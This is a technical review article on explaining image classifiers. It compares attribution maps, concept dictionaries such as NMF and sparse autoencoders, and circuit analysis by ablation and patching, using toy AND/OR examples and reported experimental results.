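# Combining local explanations, concept dictionaries and circuit analysis in image models

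## Three ways to explain an image model

Image models are neural networks that take a picture as input and return information about it, most often the name of what it shows. Training sets a network's millions of numerical weights but doesn't label what they do, so even the people who trained a model usually cannot say why it named one picture correctly and another incorrectly. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such results, and it has three main families of methods for image models. Local explanations mark the parts of one picture that mattered for one output. Concept dictionaries list the visual patterns that a network encodes across many pictures. Circuit analysis traces which internal parts produce an output, and through which connections.

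*From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) describes the interpretability toolbox for computer vision as mature, listing attribution, feature visualisation, concept-based and circuit-based methods. *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, a tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR, describes the field as fragmented, with no unified framework and no standard way to evaluate results. Both descriptions fit, because the separate tools are good enough to use, but it is still unclear whether their outputs are parts of one explanation or answers to different questions.

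### Inside an image classifier

A classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a layer computes for a given picture are its activations. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities.

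Convolutional networks run the same small detectors at every position in an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer of such a network as a cube of activations. Two axes of the cube give the position, and the third gives the channel, or detector. Each cell holds how strongly one detector fires at one position. Summing over channels gives a total for each position but loses which detectors fired, while summing over positions gives a total for each detector but loses where it fired.

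Vision transformers instead cut the picture into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and keep one vector, called a token, for each patch. With patches of that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. An extra class token, which has no patch, collects information from the others, and in the standard design the classifier uses only its final value. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a token's current vector, so the vector is a running sum of everything earlier parts have written, called the residual stream. This makes it possible to list what each head and MLP added. But attention mixes tokens, so by the later layers each token holds information from all over the picture, and crediting token 57 is no longer the same as crediting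 the pixels of patch 57.

### Local explanations: where

A local explanation accounts for one output on one picture. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who wants the reasons for one patient's X-ray result. The survey calls an explanation semi-local if it covers a class, such as one species of bird, and global if it covers the whole model. The usual local explanation is an attribution map, which scores each pixel's contribution to the chosen logit.

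Gradient times input takes about the least computation of any local explanation method. The gradient measures how fast the output f changes when pixel x_i changes a little, and the pixel's score is x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. For a linear function, the scores add up to the change in output from an all-zero input. They go wrong where the function has flattened out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output rises from 0 to about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so x gets a score of about 0.034 even though it is the only cause of the output.

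Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For images, the baseline is often a black picture. The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the score in the one-variable example is the full 0.993. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough. However, the scores depend on the baseline. A black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so its score is zero no matter how much the network relied on it being black.

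Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, using a rule at each layer to divide it among the units. In the basic rule, unit i receives a share of unit j's relevance equal to its share of j's input: R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) · R_j, where w_ij is the weight from i to j. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) reports that the original LRP rules, apart from fixes for numerical stability, match gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Sarpong and Commey limit the equivalence to ReLU networks that have no constant terms and use the same rule in every layer. In practice people mix rules across layers, so the equivalence no longer holds.

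Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each channel, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions and uses that average as the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives a coarse heatmap. The weights measure how important each channel is to the class, but the heatmap doesn't show which channels contributed because Grad-CAM has added them together.

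The usual test of a map is a pair of curves from *RISE* (2018), a paper that also proposed an attribution method based on random masks. Deletion sets pixels to zero, the most important first, and records the class score after each step. A good map makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a featureless version of the picture, such as a heavy blur, and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out that the score in such tests may drop simply because a half-erased picture is unlike anything in the training data.

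Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, such a disagreement reveals something about the model only if both methods use the same baseline, path and way of removing features, and otherwise it reflects differences in those choices.

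Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on large vision models, reports user tests in which attribution maps were enough to spot biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. One of Fel's two hypotheses for this failure is that a map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there. If a map highlights a dog's head, the model could be responding to the fur texture, the floppy ears or the collar.

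### Concept dictionaries: what

The obvious place to look for the "what" is the single neuron, and many neurons have a clear meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors and dog-head detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It also describes a neuron there that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Pictures optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it isn't responding to a subtle property that all three share. Neurons like this, which respond to unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

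Neurons seem to respond to unrelated things partly because this lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 and saw the next layer spread its signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which they call superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and later layers can still tell the car and dog signals apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

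If meaning is spread across neurons, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) is a better unit of analysis than a single neuron. A concept dictionary is a learned set of directions d_1, d_2, … whose weighted sums approximate a layer's activations: a ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … The weights z, called the activation's code, give the amount of each concept in it. Some methods find the directions by factorising a matrix of activations, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn them with a small network. In an SAE, an encoder computes z = ReLU(W a + b), a decoder reconstructs the activation from z, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the layer has neurons, and the penalty keeps all but a few of the weights in z at zero for any given input. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes the resulting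 features as sparse and often easier to interpret than the original polysemantic activations.

A person or another model then describes each entry based on the images that activate it most strongly. Dictionaries are usually scored on reconstruction error and sparsity, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Neither score takes the network's decision into account. A dictionary can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly and still contain entries that no later layer uses, so careful researchers also put the reconstructed activations back into the network and check that the output is preserved.

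### Circuits: how

A circuit is a set of internal parts (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. Nodes can be neurons, channels, attention heads, MLPs or concept directions. Olah and colleagues read their circuits directly from the weights. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a curve of positive numbers, so the later unit responds to matching pieces of curve at each point along the line. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative, so those detectors suppress the later unit.

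Most later work tests circuits by intervening on the network. Ablation replaces a part's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or the average over a dataset, and measures the effect on the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that both values push a network into states it would never reach on its own. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by using a value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for language models, and it also applies to images. For example, a researcher can run a model on a clean picture of a dog and on a corrupted copy with the dog painted over, saving the activations from both runs. The researcher then repeats one run with a single activation replaced by its value from the other, and measures how much the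 "dog" logit changes.

Copying clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run (noising) tests whether the part is necessary for that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Patching needs a fresh run for every part, and a large network has a great many parts. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast substitute, estimates all the effects together from gradients:

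effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂f/∂a

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scores every edge of a network this way with two forward passes and one backward pass. The formula is again gradient times input, applied to an internal part, with the corrupted run as the baseline. It has the same problem in flat regions. *AtP* (2024) documents parts that the estimate misses because attention has saturated or because positive and negative effects cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes to screen all attention heads with the fast estimate, flag the doubtful ones and use second derivatives to correct only those. Other researchers integrate gradients along a path to make the circuits more faithful, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews this variant. Circuit researchers have in effect moved from gradient times input to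 integrated gradients inside the network, as attribution researchers did at the pixels.

Researchers typically check a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it and testing whether the behaviour persists. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test only whether the parts they found are enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, in which patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effects should hold on new examples. A circuit that meets this standard may still not be the smallest possible.

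| | Local explanation | Concept dictionary | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Where in the picture? | What does the network represent? | How does it produce the output? |
| Unit | Pixel or region | Direction in activation space | Node or edge |
| Usual scope | One picture | A class or a whole dataset | One behaviour, on a chosen set of inputs |
| Usual test | Insertion and deletion | Reconstruction and sparsity | Ablation and patching |

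### Two concepts, two models

A small example shows how far apart the families can land even when every calculation is right. Suppose a dictionary has found two concepts, whiskers and pointed ears, in a layer of two different classifiers. Write c1 and c2 for the amount of each. One picture activates both fully, so c1 = c2 = 1, and the baseline is a picture with neither, c1 = c2 = 0. From the concepts to the "cat" score, the classifiers compute:

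- Model A: max(0, c1 + c2 − 1)
- Model B: min(1, c1 + c2)

Models A and B both give the picture a score of 1 and the baseline a score of 0. Model A works like an AND gate and needs both concepts, while Model B works like an OR gate and needs only one.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the picture | 1 | 1 |
| Dictionary code (c1, c2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, per concept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
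| Gradient times input, per concept | 1 | 0 |
| Score lost by removing one concept | 1 | 0 |
| Score lost by removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Score gained by adding one concept to the baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient circuit | Both concepts | Either one |

The dictionary code is the same for both models because it describes what is present at the layer, and the models differ only in what they do afterwards. Integrated gradients depends on that later computation but still gives identical results. On the straight path from baseline to picture, both concepts grow together from 0 to 1, so their sum grows from 0 to 2. Model A's output is flat until the sum reaches 1, then rises with slope 1. Model B's output rises with slope 1 until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. In each model the slope is 1 for half of the path, so each concept receives 0.5, and the average does not show which half it was.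 A different path would not help, because any method that divides the full difference of 1 between the concepts and treats interchangeable concepts equally must give each 0.5 in both models.

Gradient times input does separate the models, because it uses only the gradient at the end of the path, where A's output is still rising and B's has levelled off. In this example, each score equals the effect of removing that concept alone. But the scores total 2 in A and 0 in B, while the real difference in output is 1 in both. They would therefore overestimate the effect of removing both concepts by 1 in A and underestimate it by 1 in B.

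Shrikumar and colleagues use the network Model B to illustrate saturation. When both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing and the gradient is zero. They consider this a defect of the methods that give zero here, because the inputs plainly did produce the output. But zero is the useful result for someone who wants to know whether a classifier would still recognise a cat with its ears hidden. Both views are reasonable, and they differ on whether an explanation should divide credit for the score among the inputs or predict the result of removing one.

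Circuit analysis has the same ambiguity. Noising one concept at a time finds both concepts in A and neither in B, while denoising one at a time gives the reverse result. Heimersheim and Nanda work through this pattern with AND and OR gates and relate it to transformers, where a head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND and redundant heads behave like an OR. Some language models have backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the main one. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so real redundancy may fall somewhere between A and B. Olah and colleagues report circuits in the image model InceptionV1 that implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features.

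The example also helps with a dispute over LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues require networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, and they fault LRP for breaking this rule, but Sarpong and Commey hold that LRP's standard rules comply in certain families of architecture. Model B can be built as 1 − max(0, 1 − c1 − c2). At c1 = c2 = 1 the inner unit is zero, so the constant produces the whole score and LRP passes nothing back to the concepts. Model B can also be built as max(0, c1 + c2) − max(0, c1 + c2 − 1), which gives the same outputs whenever c1 and c2 are zero or more. At c1 = c2 = 1, the basic sharing rule now gives 0.5 to each concept. This difference is a fault if the goal is to explain the function, but less clearly one if the goal is to explain how the network is wired, because a circuit also differs between the two builds.

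So the three families can miss or contradict each other's results even when none of them has made a mistake. They can also agree and still miss a real difference. The dictionary and integrated gradients both show A and B as alike, although A and B are different mechanisms. In this toy case, a table of the score at all four combinations of present and absent concepts would distinguish them. With 30 active concepts, the table would have more than a billion rows, so every practical method summarises it, each in its own way.

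### The wish to combine them

Researchers have been trying to combine these methods for almost as long as the methods have existed. In 2017 a group at Google published pictures of what individual neurons in GoogLeNet detect. When Google Research announced the 2018 article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, it said this earlier work had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The article treated feature visualisation, attribution and matrix factorisation as methods that can be combined. It paired each neuron with a picture of what activates it, called the collection a semantic dictionary, and then applied attribution to hidden layers. The combined display can show that a floppy-ear detector mattered for "Labrador retriever", where it fired, and which detectors in the layer below fed it, whereas a saliency map can show only which pixels mattered.

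The article openly acknowledges its limits. To keep the display readable, it grouped neurons by factorising the activations of a single picture, so the groups could not be reused on the next picture. It chose activation times gradient as its attribution method for simplicity, remarking that almost any other method would have suited its purposes. That is fair for a demonstration of interfaces, but the choice matters for an explanation, because switching to integrated gradients would erase the difference between models A and B. The article does acknowledge that attribution depends on the path taken. It responds that this is hardly a problem between neighbouring layers, whose relation is nearly linear, and reports from experience that attribution from high-level features to the output had been fairly consistent. It does not test whether the combined displays are faithful.

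Two years later, *Zoom In* combined a different pair, concepts and circuits. It proposed that features, understood as directions, are the basic units of a network, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. It called all three claims speculative. In its evidence for curve detectors, concepts and circuits support each other. Four arguments concern what the neurons respond to: optimised images, photographs from the dataset, synthetic curves, and photographs rotated step by step. Three concern wiring: how earlier units build the detector, which later units use it, and whether weights set by hand from that understanding reproduce its behaviour. This programme makes almost no use of per-picture attribution. Its main obstacle was polysemantic neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them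 stands for 25 possible connections that can't be read separately. Later sparse dictionaries address this problem.

Olah and colleagues also complained that the field did not agree on how to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred falsifiable claims about small circuits, such as a prediction of what will change when someone edits a weight. They were writing about convolutional networks, and the move to transformers has reopened much of the work. *ConEx* (2026) finds that concept-based frameworks still focus largely on convolutional networks, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the mechanistic study of vision transformers as still emerging.

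### What a joint framework would need

Pixels, directions and attention heads cannot be compared one to one. The concept direction is the natural candidate for a shared unit, because attribution can score concepts as easily as pixels and a circuit can have concepts as its nodes. But a dictionary never rebuilds a layer exactly, and the remainder also affects the output. A framework built on concepts therefore has to count the remainder separately, or its totals will not match the network's.

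**Compatible scopes.** In model B, neither ears nor whiskers are necessary for a picture that contains both, because either one is enough. If a cat's ears are out of frame, whiskers become necessary. A faithful circuit for a dataset that includes pictures of each kind must therefore contain both concepts. Averaging local results does not solve this, since a concept that helps a class in half of the pictures and hurts it in the rest averages to zero. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* notes that SAE-based work tends to describe behaviour on individual inputs, and that a reliable global picture often takes compute-intensive attribution over a whole dataset. Patching results also hold only for the kinds of input pairs used to produce them.

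A measure suited to one method, such as reconstruction accuracy for dictionaries or deletion curves for local explanations, can't validate another. A fairer comparison would have each method predict the effect of the same intervention, such as how much the score falls when one concept is removed, and then test the predictions by carrying it out. The 0.5 from integrated gradients would be a wrong prediction for both models, but it was never meant as a prediction, so the test would also have to state which question it is scoring. It would also have to define removal, because a network can respond differently to blackening a pixel, setting a concept to zero, and substituting an activation from another image.

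## Scoring dictionary concepts with attribution

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) made the first formal link between concept dictionaries and attribution. They observed that the concept methods of the time all extracted a set of concepts from a layer, then scored how much each concept mattered to a class. They showed that extraction is dictionary learning and that scoring is attribution applied to concepts instead of pixels. A researcher can therefore choose the dictionary and the attribution method separately and test each with tools from its own field.

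### One equation, four constraints

TCAV, the oldest method in this line, needs a person to choose the concept and collect pictures of it. That person then trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of these pictures from those of random pictures, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept. Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE) needs no labelled concepts. It cuts the pictures of a class into segments, runs each segment through the network and groups the activations into clusters. Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE) factorises the activations at every position of a convolutional layer. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that ACE fills the area around each segment with a neutral value, which can distort the activations, and that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. Their method,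 also called CRAFT, uses rectangular crops and averages each crop's activations over all positions before factorising them.

All of these methods fit one equation. Split the network at a layer, so that h turns a picture into activations and g turns the activations into an output. Stack the activations of many pictures or crops as the rows of a matrix A. Each method then looks for a matrix V, whose columns are the concept directions, and a matrix U of coefficients, such that

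A ≈ U Vᵀ

Each row of U is the code of one picture. Every method minimises the squared error ‖A − UVᵀ‖², and only the constraints differ.

| Dictionary | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | One concept per crop |
| PCA (a variant of ICE) | The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1 | Best reconstruction, negative coefficients allowed |
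| Non-negative factorisation, NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers in U or V | Concepts can only add up |
| SAE | A neural network computes U from A, with few non-zero entries | Scales to very large dictionaries |

A dictionary's constraints determine what it can express. K-means replaces each activation with the nearest cluster centre, so its reconstructions stay close to real activations. But a crop that shows both a dog and grass has to count as one or the other. PCA finds directions along which the pictures vary, so it can miss the dog's head if every picture in the class has one. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, which a ReLU layer never produces. NMF builds each activation by adding parts that people tend to find easy to interpret.

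Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layers of three networks, using 10 ImageNet classes. They report 16,000 images per class, presumably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training pictures per class. These are the results for ResNet50:

| | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
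| Change between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance of reconstructions from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Reconstruction errors were higher on MobileNetV2 (0.73, 0.84 and 0.75) and EfficientNetV2 (0.60, 0.72 and 0.63), with the methods in the same order. NMF came second on error, sparsity and stability in all three networks, and Fel and colleagues chose it as the best compromise. They did not measure SAEs, which appear only in their equation and in one visual comparison, where the SAE has just ten concepts. The 2023 results therefore provide little evidence about the large dictionaries that researchers use now. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which arranges concepts in a graph and reports which ones mattered, where and how much, still evaluates them on reconstruction, sparsity, stability and distance from real data.

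### Attribution on the coefficients

A concept can help reconstruct an activation without affecting the classifier's decision. For example, grass may account for much of the activation on a picture of a St Bernard but have no effect on the classification. To measure each concept's effect on the output, Fel and colleagues feed the reconstruction into the rest of the network, y = g(uVᵀ), and treat the code u as the input. Any attribution method for pixels then works on concepts. Occlusion, for example, sets one coefficient to zero and records the change in y.

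Seen this way, the older importance scores are attribution methods too. TCAV uses the plain gradient with respect to a concept. CRAFT uses total Sobol indices from sensitivity analysis. It repeatedly multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, then estimates how much of the resulting variance in the output would remain if all concepts but one were held fixed. This captures a concept's interactions with others as well as its separate effect. Fel and colleagues derived seven further scores, including concept versions of integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE.

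The deletion and insertion tests can also be applied to concepts, using coefficients instead of pixels. A third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of those concepts' scores. On ResNet50, the average results across eight attribution methods were better towards the end of the network on all three tests.

### Why the penultimate layer is easy

At the penultimate layer there is a proof. Only a linear step separates that layer from the logit, y = a·W + b, where W holds the weights for one class and b is a constant. Replacing a with its reconstruction gives

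y = b + Σ_i c_i, with c_i = u_i (v_i · W)

Here v_i is the direction of concept i. Each concept adds a fixed amount c_i to the logit, no matter which other concepts are present. Deleting concepts in decreasing order of c_i therefore gives the lowest possible logit after every step, and inserting them in that order gives the highest. Fel and colleagues prove this using matroids, combinatorial structures in which always taking the best next item gives the best overall result.

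Several attribution methods recover this order. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all yield c_i. (The paper's appendix gives ½c_i for integrated gradients. This must be an error, because the scores have to add up to y − b, but a constant factor does not change the ranking.) RISE yields b + ½Σ_j c_j + ½c_i, which also ranks the concepts by c_i. All four methods are therefore optimal on deletion and insertion and have a correlation of 1 on the random-removal test.

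Other methods fail even when the score is linear. Suppose three concepts have coefficients 2, 1 and 0, and their directions add 1, 1.5 and 4 to the logit per unit. Their contributions are then 2, 1.5 and 0. The plain gradient ranks the third concept first although the picture doesn't contain it, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the code. VarGrad uses the variance of those gradients, which are constant for a linear score, so it gives every concept zero. The Sobol index is c_i² divided by the sum of all the squares, so it ranks a concept that lowers the logit by 2 equally with one that raises it by 2. CRAFT uses Sobol indices to score importance, so its score is not on the list of optimal methods.

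The proof applies to the logit of the reconstruction. The logit of the real picture has one more term, (a − uVᵀ)·W, which is not assigned to any concept. With a relative error of 0.57, the remainder a − uVᵀ is more than half as long as the activation, and its effect on the logit depends on its component along W. The deletion test cannot measure this effect because it starts from the reconstruction. Reconstruction error is also a problem when the dictionary describes pictures instead of activations. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) applies occlusion, gradient and propagation methods to a predefined dictionary of image pieces, such as edges at particular positions, and warns that feeding the reconstructed picture to the classifier can change both the prediction and the strategy behind it.

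The proof does not hold at earlier layers because nonlinear steps follow them, so the effect of removing one concept depends on which others are present. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave different results for the AND and OR classifiers in the previous section. Sometimes no ranking can be optimal. Suppose a later part of the network computes max(whiskers, ears) + 0.6 × fur, and a picture contains all three at strength 1, for a score of 1.6. The best single deletion is fur, which lowers the score to 1. The best pair to delete is whiskers and ears, which lowers it to 0.6, while deleting fur and either of the others leaves it at 1. A ranking must therefore put fur first to get the best single deletion, but then its top two concepts cannot be the best pair.

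So concept scores are most trustworthy at the penultimate layer, but by then the network has done most of its computation. The result is still useful wherever the final readout is linear. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies it to DINO, a vision transformer, by multiplying each concept's average coefficient by the concept's alignment with a linear readout trained for a particular task.

A linear readout also makes it simple to compare two classes. If a concept raises the "lemon" and "orange" logits equally, it does not explain why the model chose one over the other, and replacing W with the difference between the two classes' weights cancels its contribution. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) scores concepts for pairs of classes on individual images, on the grounds that earlier scores may overlook the concepts behind a classifier's uncertainty.

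### From one picture to a class

Earlier concept methods mostly gave each concept one score for a whole class. Attribution on the coefficients gives each concept a score for every picture, and Fel and colleagues combine these scores into two class-level measures. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important in a picture of the class. Reliability is the classifier's accuracy on the pictures where that concept is the most important.

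A strategic cluster graph places each picture according to its concept scores and colours it by its top concept. Pictures are close together if the network classified them for similar reasons, even if their activations differ. For "espresso", the largest cluster is the coffee in the cup, and the others include foam and bubbles, latte art, transparent cups of black liquid, and cup handles. The clusters for "zucchini" include sliced zucchini, stacked zucchini, the flower, the spotted skin, and a zucchini in a vegetable garden. Averaging the scores over the class would give a single ranking of concepts, which would not show that the flower is decisive for some zucchini pictures and matters little for the rest.

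The class "lemon" shows how this helps explain errors. Peel texture is the top concept in 90% of the pictures. A pile of round yellow objects is the top concept in far fewer, and the classifier gets only 40% of those right. Its mistakes include an orange it took for a lemon because of the peel and a cathedral roof it took for one because of the wedge shape.

Prevalence counts only the top concept, so a concept that always comes a close second has a prevalence of zero. Low reliability doesn't prove that a concept misleads the network, since the pictures containing it, such as those of piled fruit, may simply be harder to classify. Deleting the concept from those pictures and checking whether accuracy rises would distinguish between the two explanations.

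### Do people learn more from "what" than from "where"?

CRAFT had already combined both kinds of information for single pictures. It finds the code of a new picture by holding V fixed and solving for the non-negative coefficients that fit best. It then differentiates through that solution to trace each coefficient back to the pixels and draw a heatmap for each concept. In one example, ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain this label, but CRAFT's maps mark the ground as "dirt" and the astronaut's trousers as "ski pants", both common in pictures of people shovelling.

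Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output on seven new pictures without explanations. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means no benefit. Each of the three concept conditions had 22 to 32 participants per task.

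| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the husky task, where the goal is to spot a bias in the classifier, "what" alone did about as well as "where" alone (1.38 against 1.34 for Grad-CAM), and the two together did clearly better. By the last round, participants with the full explanation predicted the model's output correctly 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without an explanation. In the leaf task, which requires expert knowledge, the advantage over the best attribution map was only 0.02, too small to mean much with groups of this size. In the fox task, which involves complex failures, people with concept explanations did worse than people with none.

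This only partly supports Fel's hypothesis that heatmaps fail because they leave out what the network detected. Adding concepts helped most with spotting a simple bias, where heatmaps already worked, and did not help with the complex failures that had prompted the search for a better method.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

A concept score is only as stable as the concept. NMF has no unique solution, although CRAFT's runs varied little. SAE dictionaries vary much more between runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs repeatedly on the same activations, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they matched each concept in one to a concept in the other and averaged the cosine similarities, so identical dictionaries would score 1. TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest coefficients, scored about 0.5 on DINOv2. In one pair of runs,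 the closest match to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58. A ranking of concepts may therefore reflect the SAE's training run as much as the network.

Their remedy limits where a concept direction can lie. In an ordinary SAE it can point anywhere. An archetypal SAE builds every direction as a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. DINOv2 produces over 250 million activations in one pass through ImageNet, too many to average directly, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centres. A relaxed version also allows a small deviation:

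D = WC + Λ

Here D holds the concept directions, C the fixed centres, W the learned weights and Λ the deviation, whose size is limited. On DINOv2, this raised stability from 0.542 to 0.927 and explained almost as much of the variance (89.3% against 89.5%). A form of NMF was about as stable (0.933) but explained only 55.5% of the variance.

The relaxed version also did better on two new tests. The first measures how closely the dictionary's directions match the classifier's class weights, which matters for attribution because c_i depends on that alignment. For the convolutional network ConvNeXt, with 32,000 concepts and the loosest limit, the average best match rose from 0.17 to 0.56. But with 512 concepts, the relaxed version scored 0.12, lower than the ordinary SAE. The second test uses collages of known objects to test whether a single concept can detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy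 rose from 81% to 94%.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the stability result. The archetypal runs all start from the same dictionary, made up of the shared centres, while ordinary SAEs usually start from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung reran the public example on DINOv2 and measured the distance between two trained dictionaries, where lower means more alike. Randomly started ordinary SAEs scored 0.433 and archetypal SAEs 0.243, but ordinary SAEs that started from the shared centres scored 0.068 and explained slightly more of the variance than the archetypal ones. In a language model, archetypal SAEs given different random starts were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens of text, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs.

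The image experiment covers only one class, rabbits, with one group of settings, so the constraint could still help in other cases. But the experiment does show that 0.927 is not evidence that independent runs converge on the same concepts. A shared starting point is still useful, for instance when two teams want to compare scores for the same concept, but agreement that comes from it is no reason to think the concepts belong to the network. The gains on the two other tests may be real, and a comparison with ordinary SAEs started from the same centres would show how much of the gains comes from the constraint.

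Other attempts to solve this come from research on language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that longer SAE training doesn't remove the instability, and that automatic labelling can give plausible descriptions to features that other seeds do not reproduce. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a concept is real. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties the direction that detects each feature to the direction that reconstructs it, and finds better agreement between seeds.

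### Using concepts to correct a heatmap

A dictionary can also improve an attribution map. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Sula, 2026) builds on TransMM, which multiplies a vision transformer's attention values by their gradients and carries the result through the layers. Sula trains SAEs on the residual stream and, for each image patch, multiplies each SAE feature's activation by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that activation. These products form a gate that strengthens or weakens the patch's attention scores before TransMM carries them through the layers.

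Sula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy pictures and natural images, using three measures of whether the patches marked as important affect the output. The method improved SaCo by 10.5–34.8%, Faithfulness Correlation by 9.7–43.0% and Pixel Flipping by 1.8–10.8%, and no measure got worse on any dataset. On the X-rays, Faithfulness Correlation rose from 0.309 to 0.442. An earlier project page, Sula (2025), *Feature-Gradient Attribution*, lists a SaCo gain of 44.3% for endoscopy, above the thesis's range. The page also reports that the SAE features beat randomised controls, so the learned directions contribute something an arbitrary gate would not.

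The user still gets a heatmap, which doesn't show which concepts the gate used to change it. Sula later examined some of these concepts and found gates that suppressed blurred areas, watermarks and, in pictures labelled by clothing, faces. But these cases come from the 100 images with the largest improvements, and many of the features remained hard to interpret. An SAE can evidently make a heatmap more faithful without making it easier to understand.

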